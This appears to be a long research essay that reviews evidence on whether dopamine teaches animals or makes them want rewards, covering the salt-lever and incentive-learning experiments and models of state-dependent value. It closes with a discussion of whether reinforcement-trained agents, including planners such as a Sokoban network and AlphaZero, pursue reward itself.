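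Even when no drug blocks dopamine, differences in rats' dopamine systems correlate with differences in their behavior. Amissah, Tripi and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*, sorted male rats by how strongly they reacted to a drug that activates D2 dopamine receptors. The strong responders did more sign-tracking. This correlation fits a link between dopamine and the pull of cues, but it doesn't show whether dopamine creates that pull through learning or increases it at the moment of action.

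Heck and colleagues describe a compromise in which dopamine makes animals both want and learn. On this view, sign-trackers rely mainly on model-free learning and use dopamine prediction errors to learn how attractive the lever is. Goal-trackers rely more on model-based learning, which corrects mistakes about what happens next rather than how good it is. This explains why sign-trackers keep approaching the lever after the food has become less appealing, as a cached value would predict. It also means that goal-tracking without dopamine doesn't show that all reward learning can happen without it.

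### The evidence that dopamine teaches

The case for dopamine as a teaching signal began with recordings. Dudhabhate and Costa report that in the early experiments on macaques, between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons responded as a prediction error signal would. The match is close, but recordings can't show whether dopamine causes learning. Berridge argues that learning happens elsewhere in the brain and that dopamine neurons receive the results and use them to generate "wanting".

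To test for causation, researchers can change the signal with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. A laser can then switch those neurons on or off within a fraction of a second. Steinberg and colleagues used this technique to test Kamin's blocking effect in rats. They stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about the second cue after all. The reward matched the prediction, which should have left δ at 0, but the laser supplied an artificial error.

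Conversely, when researchers briefly silence dopamine neurons as a reward arrives, animals learn as if the reward had been disappointing. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (Long and Masmanidis, 2025) also describes a possible mechanism for this learning. Dopamine strengthens connections between neurons in the striatum, but only if it arrives within about two seconds after those connections were active. This timing rule could solve part of the credit-assignment problem by strengthening the connections that were active just before a good result.

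Supporters of incentive salience can reply that the laser in the blocking experiment made the second cue more "wanted" without teaching the rat to predict anything. This is hard to rule out, because researchers infer what a rat predicts from what it approaches. But even then, dopamine would have changed how the rat later responded to the cue, which is a kind of learning. *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties* (Saunders, Richard and colleagues, 2018) found that dopamine neurons can turn neutral cues into motivating ones, so animals may learn what to want through dopamine. The study also found that the kind of motivation depends on which dopamine circuit is active.

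Experiments with low dopamine also count against the strict dopamine version of the split. In *Dopamine dependency for acquisition and performance of Pavlovian conditioned response*, Darvas, Wunsch and colleagues studied mice with only about 5 percent of the normal dopamine in the striatum. The mice were severely impaired in learning to approach when a cue signaled a reward. *Adaptor protein-3 produces synaptic vesicles that release phasic dopamine* describes mice whose dopamine neurons lack a gene that helps them release dopamine in bursts. These mice took longer than normal mice to learn which arm of a T-maze always held food.

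That result can be reconciled with the maze experiment with caffeine, because the two experiments measured different things. The mice with weakened bursts lacked the gene throughout, so a slow start could mean that they learned slowly or that they were slow to act on what they knew. The same ambiguity applies to the mice that Darvas and colleagues studied, since a mouse that expects food but doesn't want it may not approach. The test with L-dopa was designed to separate these possibilities, and it suggested that mice had learned the maze without dopamine.

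### A circuit that computes prediction errors

Tracing how a prediction reaches dopamine neurons made it easier to tell whether these neurons cause learning or only receive its results. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) trained mice without giving them food or drink in the task. A laser pulse that released dopamine in part of the nucleus accumbens usually followed one odor, and nothing followed another odor. They set the laser to release about as much dopamine as an unexpected drop of water would.

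Over time the dopamine response in five mice began to resemble δ. It rose at the odor that predicted the laser and dipped when the laser failed to fire. Three control mice, whose dopamine neurons couldn't respond to the laser, didn't develop this pattern. The learned responses were only about 5 percent as large as the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues think this may be because they stimulated a small area on one side of the brain, or because natural rewards bring something else that the task lacked.

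The learning had also changed neurons in the nucleus accumbens that carry a dopamine receptor called D1. They now responded more strongly to the odor that predicted the laser. They did not respond to the dopamine itself, so they behaved more like V, the predicted value, than like δ. To test how this signal affects the dopamine neurons, the researchers stimulated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice.

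Temporal-difference learning makes a clear prediction about the result. Suppose that stimulating the D1 neurons raises V from 0 to 1, holds it there for several steps and then lets it fall back to 0. With no reward and γ = 0.9, δ is 0.9 × V(next) − V(now):

| Moment | V(now) | V(next) | Predicted δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation starts | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stimulation continues | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Stimulation stops | 1 | 0 | −1 |

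The activity of the dopamine neurons followed this pattern, with a burst when the stimulation started, a low response while it continued and a dip when it ended. Campbell and colleagues call the circuit hardwired because the mice had never been trained on the task. The discount factor that best fitted this activity was 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 found in earlier work with mice waiting for rewards, though an estimate from another experiment was about 0.9.

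Berridge was therefore right that dopamine neurons receive the results of learning. But in this experiment dopamine also caused that learning, since stimulating dopamine gradually produced the new response in the D1 neurons. The experiment also gives some support for separating value from action. In some mice, the neural responses changed but the researchers detected no change in how the mice moved after the odor.

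### Is teaching dopamine's main job?

Long and Masmanidis go further and argue that the main function of dopamine neurons is to drive learning. In their view, the brief dopamine signals that natural events produce have only a small effect on what an animal does within the next second. They suspect that many earlier experiments exaggerated this effect because their laser stimulation released far more dopamine than the brain normally does.

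Coddington and Dudman tested this in 2018 by comparing their laser with a natural reward. When the laser produced as much dopamine activity as the reward, it did not make mice move. Yet the mice later preferred the place where they had received it, so they had learned. The laser made them move only when it produced about five times as much activity as the reward, and only in one of the two midbrain areas they tested.

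In another experiment that Long and Masmanidis review, researchers silenced dopamine neurons while mice were licking in anticipation of a reward. Silencing them just after the reward greatly reduced this licking, as expected if the mice were learning to expect less. Silencing them just before the reward, when the licking began, had a small effect in one midbrain area and no detectable effect in the other. The pattern reversed when the researchers silenced part of the motor cortex instead, which shows that the method could detect an effect on movement.

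In the experiment closest to Turner's pizza story, mice moved freely around an open box, and a laser released a natural amount of dopamine in a mouse's striatum whenever it made a particular small movement. The mice received no ordinary reward, but they began to make that movement more often and continued to do so after the researchers turned the laser off. The dopamine strengthened whatever movement the researchers had chosen. Turner's account requires a reward signal to work this way, though strengthening a small movement is very different from strengthening a thought about meeting friends.

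Long, Masmanidis and their colleagues also looked for rapid effects on the striatum. Silencing dopamine neurons during a reward barely changed how neurons there fired. Stimulation produced strong, rapid changes only when it released at least three to four times as much dopamine as a natural reward. But Long and Masmanidis acknowledge several objections. In several experiments, silencing dopamine neurons has changed how likely animals are to start or choose an action, which overly strong stimulation can't explain. Some dopamine neurons might specialize in movement. The brain may also release more dopamine in intense situations than it does after an unexpected drop of water.

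Incentive salience theorists can also reply that wanting something is different from moving toward it within a second. Long and Masmanidis mention that dopamine might set how attractive cues are through slower changes in its overall level. This would fit the mice on L-dopa, which seek food for hours after one injection. It would be harder to reconcile with sign-tracking if the brief burst of dopamine at the lever is what makes the rat approach.

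More direct evidence also indicates that animals need dopamine after they have finished learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* describes rats that first learned to associate a two-minute sound with food pellets. When the researchers later suppressed the dopamine pathway to the nucleus accumbens, the sound triggered less food seeking, but the rats still collected food that had arrived, so they could still move and eat.

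One result still fits poorly with incentive salience. In an experiment that Long and Masmanidis describe, releasing a natural amount of dopamine in place of a reward kept mice responding to a cue, but releasing it in place of the cue did not make them approach, even after many sessions. A defender of incentive salience could reasonably answer that dopamine adds to the pull of a cue and can't do much without one. But that would mean a burst of dopamine alone is not enough to make an animal want something.

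### How much of the dopamine version survives?

There is fairly good evidence that animals need dopamine to want rewards. Animals without it do little to seek food, even though they can find, eat and enjoy it, and blocking dopamine in a trained rat immediately makes a cue less attractive. It is unclear whether wanting depends on brief bursts of dopamine or whether a steady supply is enough.

On current evidence, dopamine seems to contribute to both wanting and learning, though the brain has other ways to learn some things about rewards. Mice can learn where food is without dopamine, and rats can learn that a lever predicts food while a drug blocks dopamine. But the claim that animals don't need dopamine to learn is too broad. The mice that lacked dopamine failed to learn a lever task, and natural amounts of dopamine are enough to teach animals to repeat an action or respond to a cue.

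Turner's claim doesn't depend on which chemical drives learning. In the REINFORCE update, R can be any number that adjusts the policy, and a brain could use several chemicals for the same purpose. The pizza story does require a signal that drives learning, and the experiments with natural amounts of dopamine make it more plausible that the brain has one.

On caffeine, the mice in the maze ate the food whenever they entered the correct arm, but they became no more likely to enter it. Under REINFORCE, each reward would have made that choice more likely immediately. Something in the mice changed, but it didn't affect their choices until dopamine returned. They may have stored a preference for the correct arm that needed dopamine to take effect, which would fit Turner's assumption that motives come from past reinforcement. Or they may have known where the food was, but not wanted it enough to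 go there until they had dopamine again.

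## Can wanting change without new learning?

An experimenter can separate the two explanations of the caffeine mice by making an animal's present need conflict with its past experience. Suppose an animal has had only bad experiences with something, and its body then changes so that the thing would now benefit it. If motivation is a cached value, the animal should avoid the thing until it has tried it again. If the brain computes motivation at the moment of choice, the animal may approach it immediately.

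Salt suits this test because a sodium shortage makes a disgustingly salty taste pleasant. Laboratory rats also get plenty of sodium in their food, so experimenters can make them need salt strongly, probably for the first time.

### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ran this test on 12 rats. (Mike Robinson is a different researcher from Siobhan and Terry Robinson.) A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. Researchers call this the "Dead Sea salt" experiment because the water had the same concentration of sodium chloride as the Dead Sea, about three times that of ordinary seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with its own sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution. A third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers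 did not affect what the rats received.

The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats overnight with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers again, without squirting anything.

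The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared in their new state. Within a few seconds they grasped, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. They had not yet tasted salt in this state, so all their memories of what followed the lever were bad.

The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the third one, so the drugs had not simply made them restless or fonder of levers. Later that day the researchers resumed the squirts, and the rats showed 40 times as many pleasure reactions to the salt as on any previous day. These pleasant tastes did not make the salt lever any more attractive, although they should have if the attraction came from learning. Several days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, even though they had not tasted the strong solution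 since the test day.

The change happened in goal-trackers as well as sign-trackers, which is surprising if goal-trackers treat a lever only as a signal. But in this experiment the solution went directly into the rats' mouths, so they had no dish to go to instead.

The experiment used only twelve rats, but others support its result. In earlier work, rats that were newly short of salt drank more of an almond or banana solution that had previously come mixed with salt. Zhang and colleagues describe recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. Neurons there fired little at a tone that predicted very salty water. After the rats became short of sodium, the neurons fired at this tone at least as strongly as at a tone for sugar, again before the rats had tasted any salt while short of it. Rats can't approach or nibble a tone, so approach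 behavior can't have caused the firing.

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive. This can't be the whole explanation, since the rats did not apply that lesson to the third lever. Steve Byrnes raises a more serious doubt in a comment on Turner's essay. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their ordinary food must have tasted a little salty. They could have learned that salt is good when the body lacks it, then applied this to a much stronger taste and need. Byrnes thinks this is less likely than an innate response, but the experiment does not rule it out.

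### Rats that had to find out

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his collaborators obtained a result that seems to be the opposite. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an experiment in which Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without rewards, so that the rats couldn't learn anything new about the sugar water during the test.

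Thirsty rats pressed more for sugar water than for dry pellets only if they had consumed both rewards while thirsty before the test. Rats without that experience pressed equally often whichever reward pressing had earned them, even though sugar water is more useful to a thirsty rat. These rats had not gone through what Dickinson and his collaborators call incentive learning, in which an animal finds out how much something is worth in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state.

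Lopez and colleagues tested whether the same holds when a need goes away. They gave 32 rats free access to water on some days and very little on others. Half the rats tasted a flavored drink on the thirsty days and half on the days with free water. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Before the final test, which again involved no rewards, half the rats in each group drank as much water as they wanted. The results show how much each group pressed compared with its last training session:

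| State in which the rats first tasted the drink | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Quenching the rats' thirst reduced their pressing only if they had already tried the drink when they weren't thirsty. The group at 107 percent pressed no less than the two thirsty groups, and its higher rate was not statistically distinguishable from theirs. With only eight rats in each group, the experiment would be weak evidence on its own, but Bernard Balleine had found the same pattern with hunger and food pellets.

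These rats relied on more than cached values. In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions for two different drinks, one first tasted while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that earned the drink they had first tasted without thirst. To do this, a rat must know which action earns which drink, so its learning was at least partly model-based, although the values it used for planning had to come from experience.

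A later finding suggests that rats can easily pick up such values without experimenters noticing. Shipley and Colwill found that rats adjusted to thirst at once if the sugar solution was weaker. Dickinson and Balleine repeated the result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which every laboratory rat has drunk while thirsty. Byrnes suspects that the same kind of accidental experience might explain the salt result.

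### Close to the reward and far from it

The salt and sugar-water experiments differ in more than the taste they used. The salt experiment measured how rats react to a cue, while the sugar-water experiment measured an action that the rats had learned for a reward. In the salt experiment, the taste followed the lever directly. In the sugar-water experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to a recess in the wall and push open a flap before it could drink.

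Balleine's work on hunger shows that these extra steps matter. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were full. Rats that had never eaten the pellets while full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to look for the food. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Opening the flap, the action closer to the food, depended on how hungry the rats were at the time, while pressing the lever depended on their past experience. The kind of reward can't explain the difference, because both actions led to the same food.

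A lever and a flap are different objects, though, and a flap may smell of food. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) dealt with this by having thirsty rats perform two actions in sequence, with no flap. Half the rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the same actions in the opposite order. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar water, the researchers gave the rats an injection that made them ill. Eight rats received it immediately, which taught them to dislike the sugar water, and eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar water.

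The next day the researchers tested both groups without any reward. The rats in the immediate-illness group performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but did not change the second. Some rats had the lever first and others had the chain first, so the difference came from an action's position in the sequence, not from the movement itself.

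The same principle helps explain a disagreement between laboratories. Robert Rescorla found that rats reduced an action after its reward became associated with illness, even without tasting the reward again. Balleine and colleagues point out that Rescorla's rats did not have to open a flap, so the action was closer to the reward. When Balleine's group removed the flap from its own equipment in 1995, the rats' hunger also began to affect their lever pressing directly.

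Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he happily set off to find more watermelon, felt queasy only when he got close to the stalls, and gagged when he tasted it. The illness had already changed how his body would react to watermelon, but it didn't affect his plan to find some until he was close to the fruit.

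An action's distance from a reward may matter because of the cues around the reward. Balleine and colleagues think that actions near a reward respond to these cues, while actions further away depend on the value the animal learned by consuming the reward. A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas supports this view. Some rats pressed a lever for salt water and got another drink for free, while for other rats the drinks were swapped. When the rats became short of salt, both groups pressed equally often, and they pressed more if they had tasted more salt water during training. The need for salt made the rats more eager in a place where they expected it, but did not direct them to the action that had produced it.

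The brain therefore seems able to compute motivation without new learning, but only within limits. A new bodily need can immediately change how attractive a nearby cue is, while plans that reach a few steps further often change only after experience.

### Does dopamine carry the change?

Robinson and Berridge found signs that dopamine might help produce the new want. They examined other rats for Fos, a protein that many neurons make after a period of activity. In rats that saw the salt lever while short of sodium, the area of the midbrain that supplies dopamine to the nucleus accumbens had over 450 percent more Fos than normal. Sodium shortage without the lever produced no significant rise there. But Fos doesn't show which of the active neurons release dopamine, or whether they caused the rats to approach the lever.

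Direct measurements also show that dopamine release depends on bodily state. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues measured dopamine release while rats chose between food and sugar solution. When a rat had its fill of one, dopamine release for that reward quickly fell. After the rat had filled up on food, dopamine release for the sugar solution also rose. *Need selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses* cites several studies in which food cues released more dopamine in hungry animals and water cues released more in thirsty ones. A signal that changes with need in this way is hard to explain as the prediction error of a learner whose value estimates don't depend on bodily state.

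Rats can still learn what a reward is worth in a new state while a drug blocks their dopamine receptors, but the drug weakens the pull of cues, according to Dayan and Berridge (2014) in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*. This difference between the two kinds of revaluation fits a role for dopamine in "wanting" but not in incentive learning.

But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect rats' appetite for salt, though it did affect how much water they drank. Temporarily shutting down the whole nucleus accumbens did reduce their motivation for salt. Appetite for salt differs from attraction to a cue for salt, so dopamine might still be necessary for the rush to the lever. Until someone blocks dopamine during that rush, the salt experiment supports the computational version more firmly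 than any claim about dopamine's role.

### Putting the body into the equations

McClure, Daw and Montague's 2003 model treats the pull of a cue as the cached value V, so it predicts that the salt lever will attract the rats only after they relearn its value by tasting the salt while short of sodium. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a cue for a disgusting taste has a value of about −1.25 after ten trials. Suppose that sodium shortage makes the same taste worth +1.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first taste in the new state produces an error of 1.25 − (−1.25) = 2.5, which raises the cue's value to −1.00. The value does not rise above zero until the seventh taste, but the real rats approached the lever before tasting the salt even once in that state.

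(Dayan and Berridge describe the 2003 model slightly differently, as identifying "wanting" with the prediction error δ. When a cue appears without warning and no reward has arrived yet, δ is simply the cue's discounted value, so this change would not save the prediction.)

Letting the reward depend on the body's state would not be enough either. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a measure of how far the body is from its balanced state to an ordinary reinforcement learner. This can explain why a salty taste is more rewarding to a rat that lacks sodium. But if the bodily state affects only r, the reward on tasting the salt, the cached value of the lever still cannot change until the rat tastes the salt in that state.

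Zhang and colleagues instead change the value at the moment when the animal meets the cue. They introduce a factor κ (kappa), which represents the current state of the body and brain and has a separate value for each kind of reward. Their model has two forms, one that multiplies and one that adds:

"wanting" = κr + γV(next)

"wanting" = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the immediate reward that the animal has learned to associate with the cue, and γV(next) is the discounted value of whatever comes later. If the animal's state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so both forms give the ordinary learned value. An appetite raises κ above 1, and having had enough lowers it toward 0. For the salt lever, r is −1.25 and nothing follows the taste, so V(next) is 0. Using natural logarithms:

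| κ | Multiplying: κ × (−1.25) | Adding: −1.25 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −2.86 |
| 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 5 | −6.25 | 0.36 |
| 12.2 | −15.25 | 1.25 |

A positive multiplier can't make −1.25 positive. It makes the lever more repulsive as the need for salt grows, which is the opposite of what happened. Adding 2.5 works because it changes −1.25 to +1.25.

A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of similar rewards. Suppose a rat has learned values of −0.5, −1 and −2 for three salty drinks. Multiplying by −1 gives 0.5, 1 and 2, so the worst drink becomes the best. Adding 2.5 gives 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which keeps the order. Zhang and colleagues prefer addition because the best reward in a family often stays the best when a change in the body makes the whole family good or bad.

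The multiplying form is for changes in strength that don't reverse the sign, such as those caused by drugs. In one experiment, rats learned that a first cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. Suppose the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The first cue has no immediate reward, so its "wanting" is κ × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whatever the value of κ. The second cue comes right before the sugar, so its "wanting" is κ × 1. If amphetamine doubles κ, the "wanting" for the second cue should double and the "wanting" for the first should stay the same. Recordings from the ventral pallidum showed this kind of selective increase in response to the second cue, both after a dose of amphetamine and in rats whose dopamine systems had become more reactive because of earlier doses.

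The κ model describes these results better than it explains them. It doesn't predict how large κ will be, and researchers choose between adding and multiplying according to whether the sign changes. Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped create the model, also point out that it leaves out how the brain makes the change. To apply the right κ, the brain must know that one lever leads to salt and the other to sugar, but a cached value is only a number that doesn't include this information.

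*Reward Bases* solves this problem by storing several numbers. For each kind of reward, such as food or water, the model learns a separate value from a separate prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

At the moment of choice it weights each value by the current need, mᵢ, and adds up the results:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose option A has a food value of 0.8 and a water value of 0.1, while option B has a food value of 0.2 and a water value of 0.6. A hungry animal might give food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2, and a thirsty one might do the reverse:

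| State | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32 | A |
| Thirsty | 0.2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.26 | 0.2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.64 | B |

The animal switches from A to B without learning anything, because the stored values stay the same and only the weights change. The salt lever can work the same way. If the rat has stored a salt value of 1 for the lever, a weight of −1.25 makes the lever repulsive in the normal state, and a weight of 1.25 makes it attractive during a shortage. If the weights never change, the model gives the same values as ordinary temporal-difference learning, so researchers could not distinguish the two models in an experiment that keeps the animals equally hungry throughout.

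*Reward Bases* also predicts that some dopamine neurons will respond more to one kind of reward than to another. The paper tests this on existing recordings of 19 neurons in one monkey as it saw pictures that predicted either juice or banana. Some neurons responded more strongly to the banana pictures and others to the juice pictures, beyond what the monkey's preferences would explain. The paper describes the test as preliminary because it used so few neurons from only one animal.

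The model explains less well why Dickinson and Dawson's rats pressed a lever more for sugar water when thirsty only after they had drunk it while thirsty. Sugar water contains water, so under the model, a rat that earned it by pressing should have stored a water value for pressing. Thirst would then raise the weight on water, and the rat should press more at once. *Reward Bases* could perhaps account for the result if the separate values faded quickly with distance from the reward, but the basic model discounts them in the same way as any other value.

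### Would planning explain it just as well?

The rat may simply be planning, since it must have some kind of model of the world if it can predict the taste of salt. It would see the lever, expect salt, realize that it needs salt and approach. If so, the salt experiment would show only that rats don't rely entirely on cached values, which researchers already knew.

Dayan and Berridge accept part of this explanation. They argue that the rats must have predicted which taste was coming, not just how good or bad it would be, because their response to the salt lever changed while their response to the sugar lever did not. Experiments on Kamin's blocking effect also suggest that animals learn which outcome to expect. When one cue already predicts a reward, animals usually learn little about a second cue presented with it, but they do learn about the second cue if researchers replace the reward with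 a different one of equal value.

A planner must also put a value on the taste it predicts, and the usual kind of planner gets this value from experience. Dayan and Berridge compare planning to searching a tree of possible futures, with the values of outcomes at its leaves. The rats had no memory of pleasant saltiness to supply such a value, since every strong salty taste they remembered was disgusting. A planner that relied on those memories would have correctly predicted salt and then stayed away from the lever.

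The experiments on incentive learning suggest that rats' plans often rely on remembered values. Planning of this kind therefore explains the salt result less well than it first seems to. It leaves out the step that matters most here, which is judging the expected salt by the body's present need instead of by memory. A planner could include that step and would then predict the result, but the prediction would come from the judgment and not from the search through possible futures.

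The rats may not have needed much of a search. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex, the brain's outer layer, still changed their learned responses when they became short of salt, although most accounts of elaborate planning give the cortex a large role. Dayan and Berridge suggest a simpler possibility, going back to Ivan Pavlov, that a cue reactivates some of the brain's response to the taste itself. The body's state could then act on this response much as it acts on the response to the real taste. Many of the salt-starved rats did begin to lick their lips or paws while the lever was out, before any salt had arrived.

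Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan had earlier proposed a different way to reconcile the experiments. The brain's planning system might predict that sugar water is good for thirst but give only an uncertain estimate of how good, because the rat has never drunk it while thirsty. If the brain relies on whichever system has the less uncertain estimate, an old habit would control the lever until the rat had tasted the drink again. A cue that leads straight to the taste involves less uncertainty, since the rat doesn't have to work out what its own actions will do, so the new value could take effect at once. On this account one model of the world could produce both results, although it would still need a way to value salt that didn't come from experience.

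Byrnes proposes that the learned part of the brain, which includes the cortex and striatum, makes two kinds of prediction. The first is a general estimate of how well things are going, much like a value function. The second is specific to the body, for example that salt is about to reach the mouth. Both kinds go to circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, older parts of the brain that monitor and regulate the body. Byrnes thinks these innate circuits evolved to follow fixed rules, such as treating the expected arrival of salt as good when the body lacks it.

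On this account, the rats in the salt experiment took the lever to mean salt was coming, both before and after the injections. Only their innate circuits' response to that prediction changed, so the rats didn't need to revise anything they had learned or imagine a chain of future events.

To explain the sugar-water result, Byrnes adds that specific predictions fade quickly when there is a delay or an intervening step, while the general estimate extends much further back in time. When a thirsty rat considers pressing the lever, its prediction of an imminent drink is too weak to set off the innate response to thirst. The general estimate is strong enough to make it press, but that estimate comes from past experience, and the rat has never found sugar water especially good while thirsty. The rat's brain contains both facts it needs, that pressing leads to sugar water and that drinking is good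 for a thirsty animal, but they are in different places and are not combined.

Byrnes's account explains the flap, the two-action sequences and the two original experiments. It resembles *Reward Bases* with an extra general value that propagates further. But Byrnes already knew many of these results when he built the account, and he acknowledges that it allows several explanations for each. For example, rats might fail to adjust to thirst because the drink was too many steps away, or because they are innately better at predicting salt than sugar water. A sharper test would vary the delay between the salt lever and the taste. If Byrnes is right, a gap of several seconds should greatly weaken the rats' rush to the lever, even if they still avoid it in their normal state.

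Byrnes also objects to calling both processes "model-based". A world model built in the cortex can include a neighbor's news that a bakery has closed, whereas an innate rule about salt responds only to the few predictions that reach it. Evolution could provide such a rule for salt because a serious shortage can kill, and similar rules probably exist for water and warmth. They can't exist for a new bakery or a job offer, which a brain can value only by learning to or by connecting them with something it already values.

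The rats had to learn that the lever signalled salt, but their past experience of the lever had taught them only to avoid it. Turner's assumption that motives come from past reinforcement therefore does not explain why they were suddenly drawn to it. Shard theory needs another explanation, most likely an innate response to the body's needs.

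## If choice runs on learned value, is reward still the goal?

The rats that rushed to the salt lever seem to have judged an outcome before it arrived. People do this many steps ahead when they plan. A 2023 note to Turner's 2022 essay limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, so it does not cover agents that plan this way. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, thinks this limit leaves out the agents that matter. Brains plan, and language models learn from text written by people who plan. An agent that can predict where each plan leads could choose the one that yields the most reward.

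### Can model-free training produce a planner?

Branwen also argues that Turner's claim fails even within its own scope, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that then does its own learning. Suppose a network chooses between two buttons, and only the left one gives reward. If the network receives no input, REINFORCE trains it to press left, and it will keep pressing left even if an engineer ends training and moves the reward to the right button.

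Now suppose the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the engineer swaps the buttons many times during training. After training, the engineer freezes the weights and swaps the buttons again. This network presses the wrong button a few times and then switches to the right one.

A short calculation explains the delay. Suppose the good button gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and the odds are 500 to 1 against a swap having just happened. A failure is four times as likely on the bad button as on the good one, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. After four failures in a row, the odds are 256 to 500, so a swap is still less likely than not. After five, they are 1,024 to 500, and changing buttons is the better choice. The REINFORCE algorithm has no representation of a swap, but it can produce a network that acts on this calculation.

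The example shows that we can't infer what a trained agent pursues from its training algorithm alone. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would prefer, because the network's whole task is to press the button that gives reward, and nobody has offered it a choice between the task and the reward.

Language models can also improve their scores without any change to their weights. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical score after each response, then prompted it again with all its earlier responses and scores. The responses improved as this record grew, even when the same model did the scoring. A model that can do this has the skill a reward optimizer would need, though it might use that skill only because of the prompt.

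In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Planning helps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game, but the researchers could predict from its internal activity, for each square, whether the agent would later step there and from which side, and whether it would push a box off that square and in which direction. These predictions formed connected routes, and they improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

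To check that the agent used the routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the boxes. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers then altered its internal activity so that it represented the short way as squares it would never enter, and the first square of the long way as its next step. With this change, the agent solved the level by the long way in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which of its three layers they altered. With random alterations of similar size, it did so in about 30 percent. Making the agent push a box the long way worked in only 56 to 81 percent of attempts.

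*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a network trained on the same game. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative value travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which leaves room for another route.

Branwen is therefore right that model-free training can produce a planner. But the plans the researchers found consist of squares, moves and boxes, which fits Turner's view. Since pushing boxes onto targets earned the reward throughout training, we can't tell from the results whether the agent would abandon the boxes if it could get the reward without them.

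### How much of the search is about reward?

Turner accepts that some planners optimize reward. In an exchange with Branwen, Turner's test was whether most of the agent's optimization comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, as in AIXI. They disagreed about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through possible moves, but it usually stops before the end of the game and uses a neural network to estimate how good the position is. Turner argues that a system built this way need not optimize for reward itself, and might instead optimize for winning or for something else that was associated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces.

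Branwen replies that the network only saves time. Suppose the network values the position after a queen capture at 0.8 and the position after a quiet move at 0.6. If the program stops searching there, it takes the queen. A longer search might reach the end of the game and find that the capture leads to a forced loss, worth 0, and the quiet move to a forced win, worth 1. The program would then play the quiet move, even though the network rated the capture higher. Branwen points out that Go programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because only the win counts.

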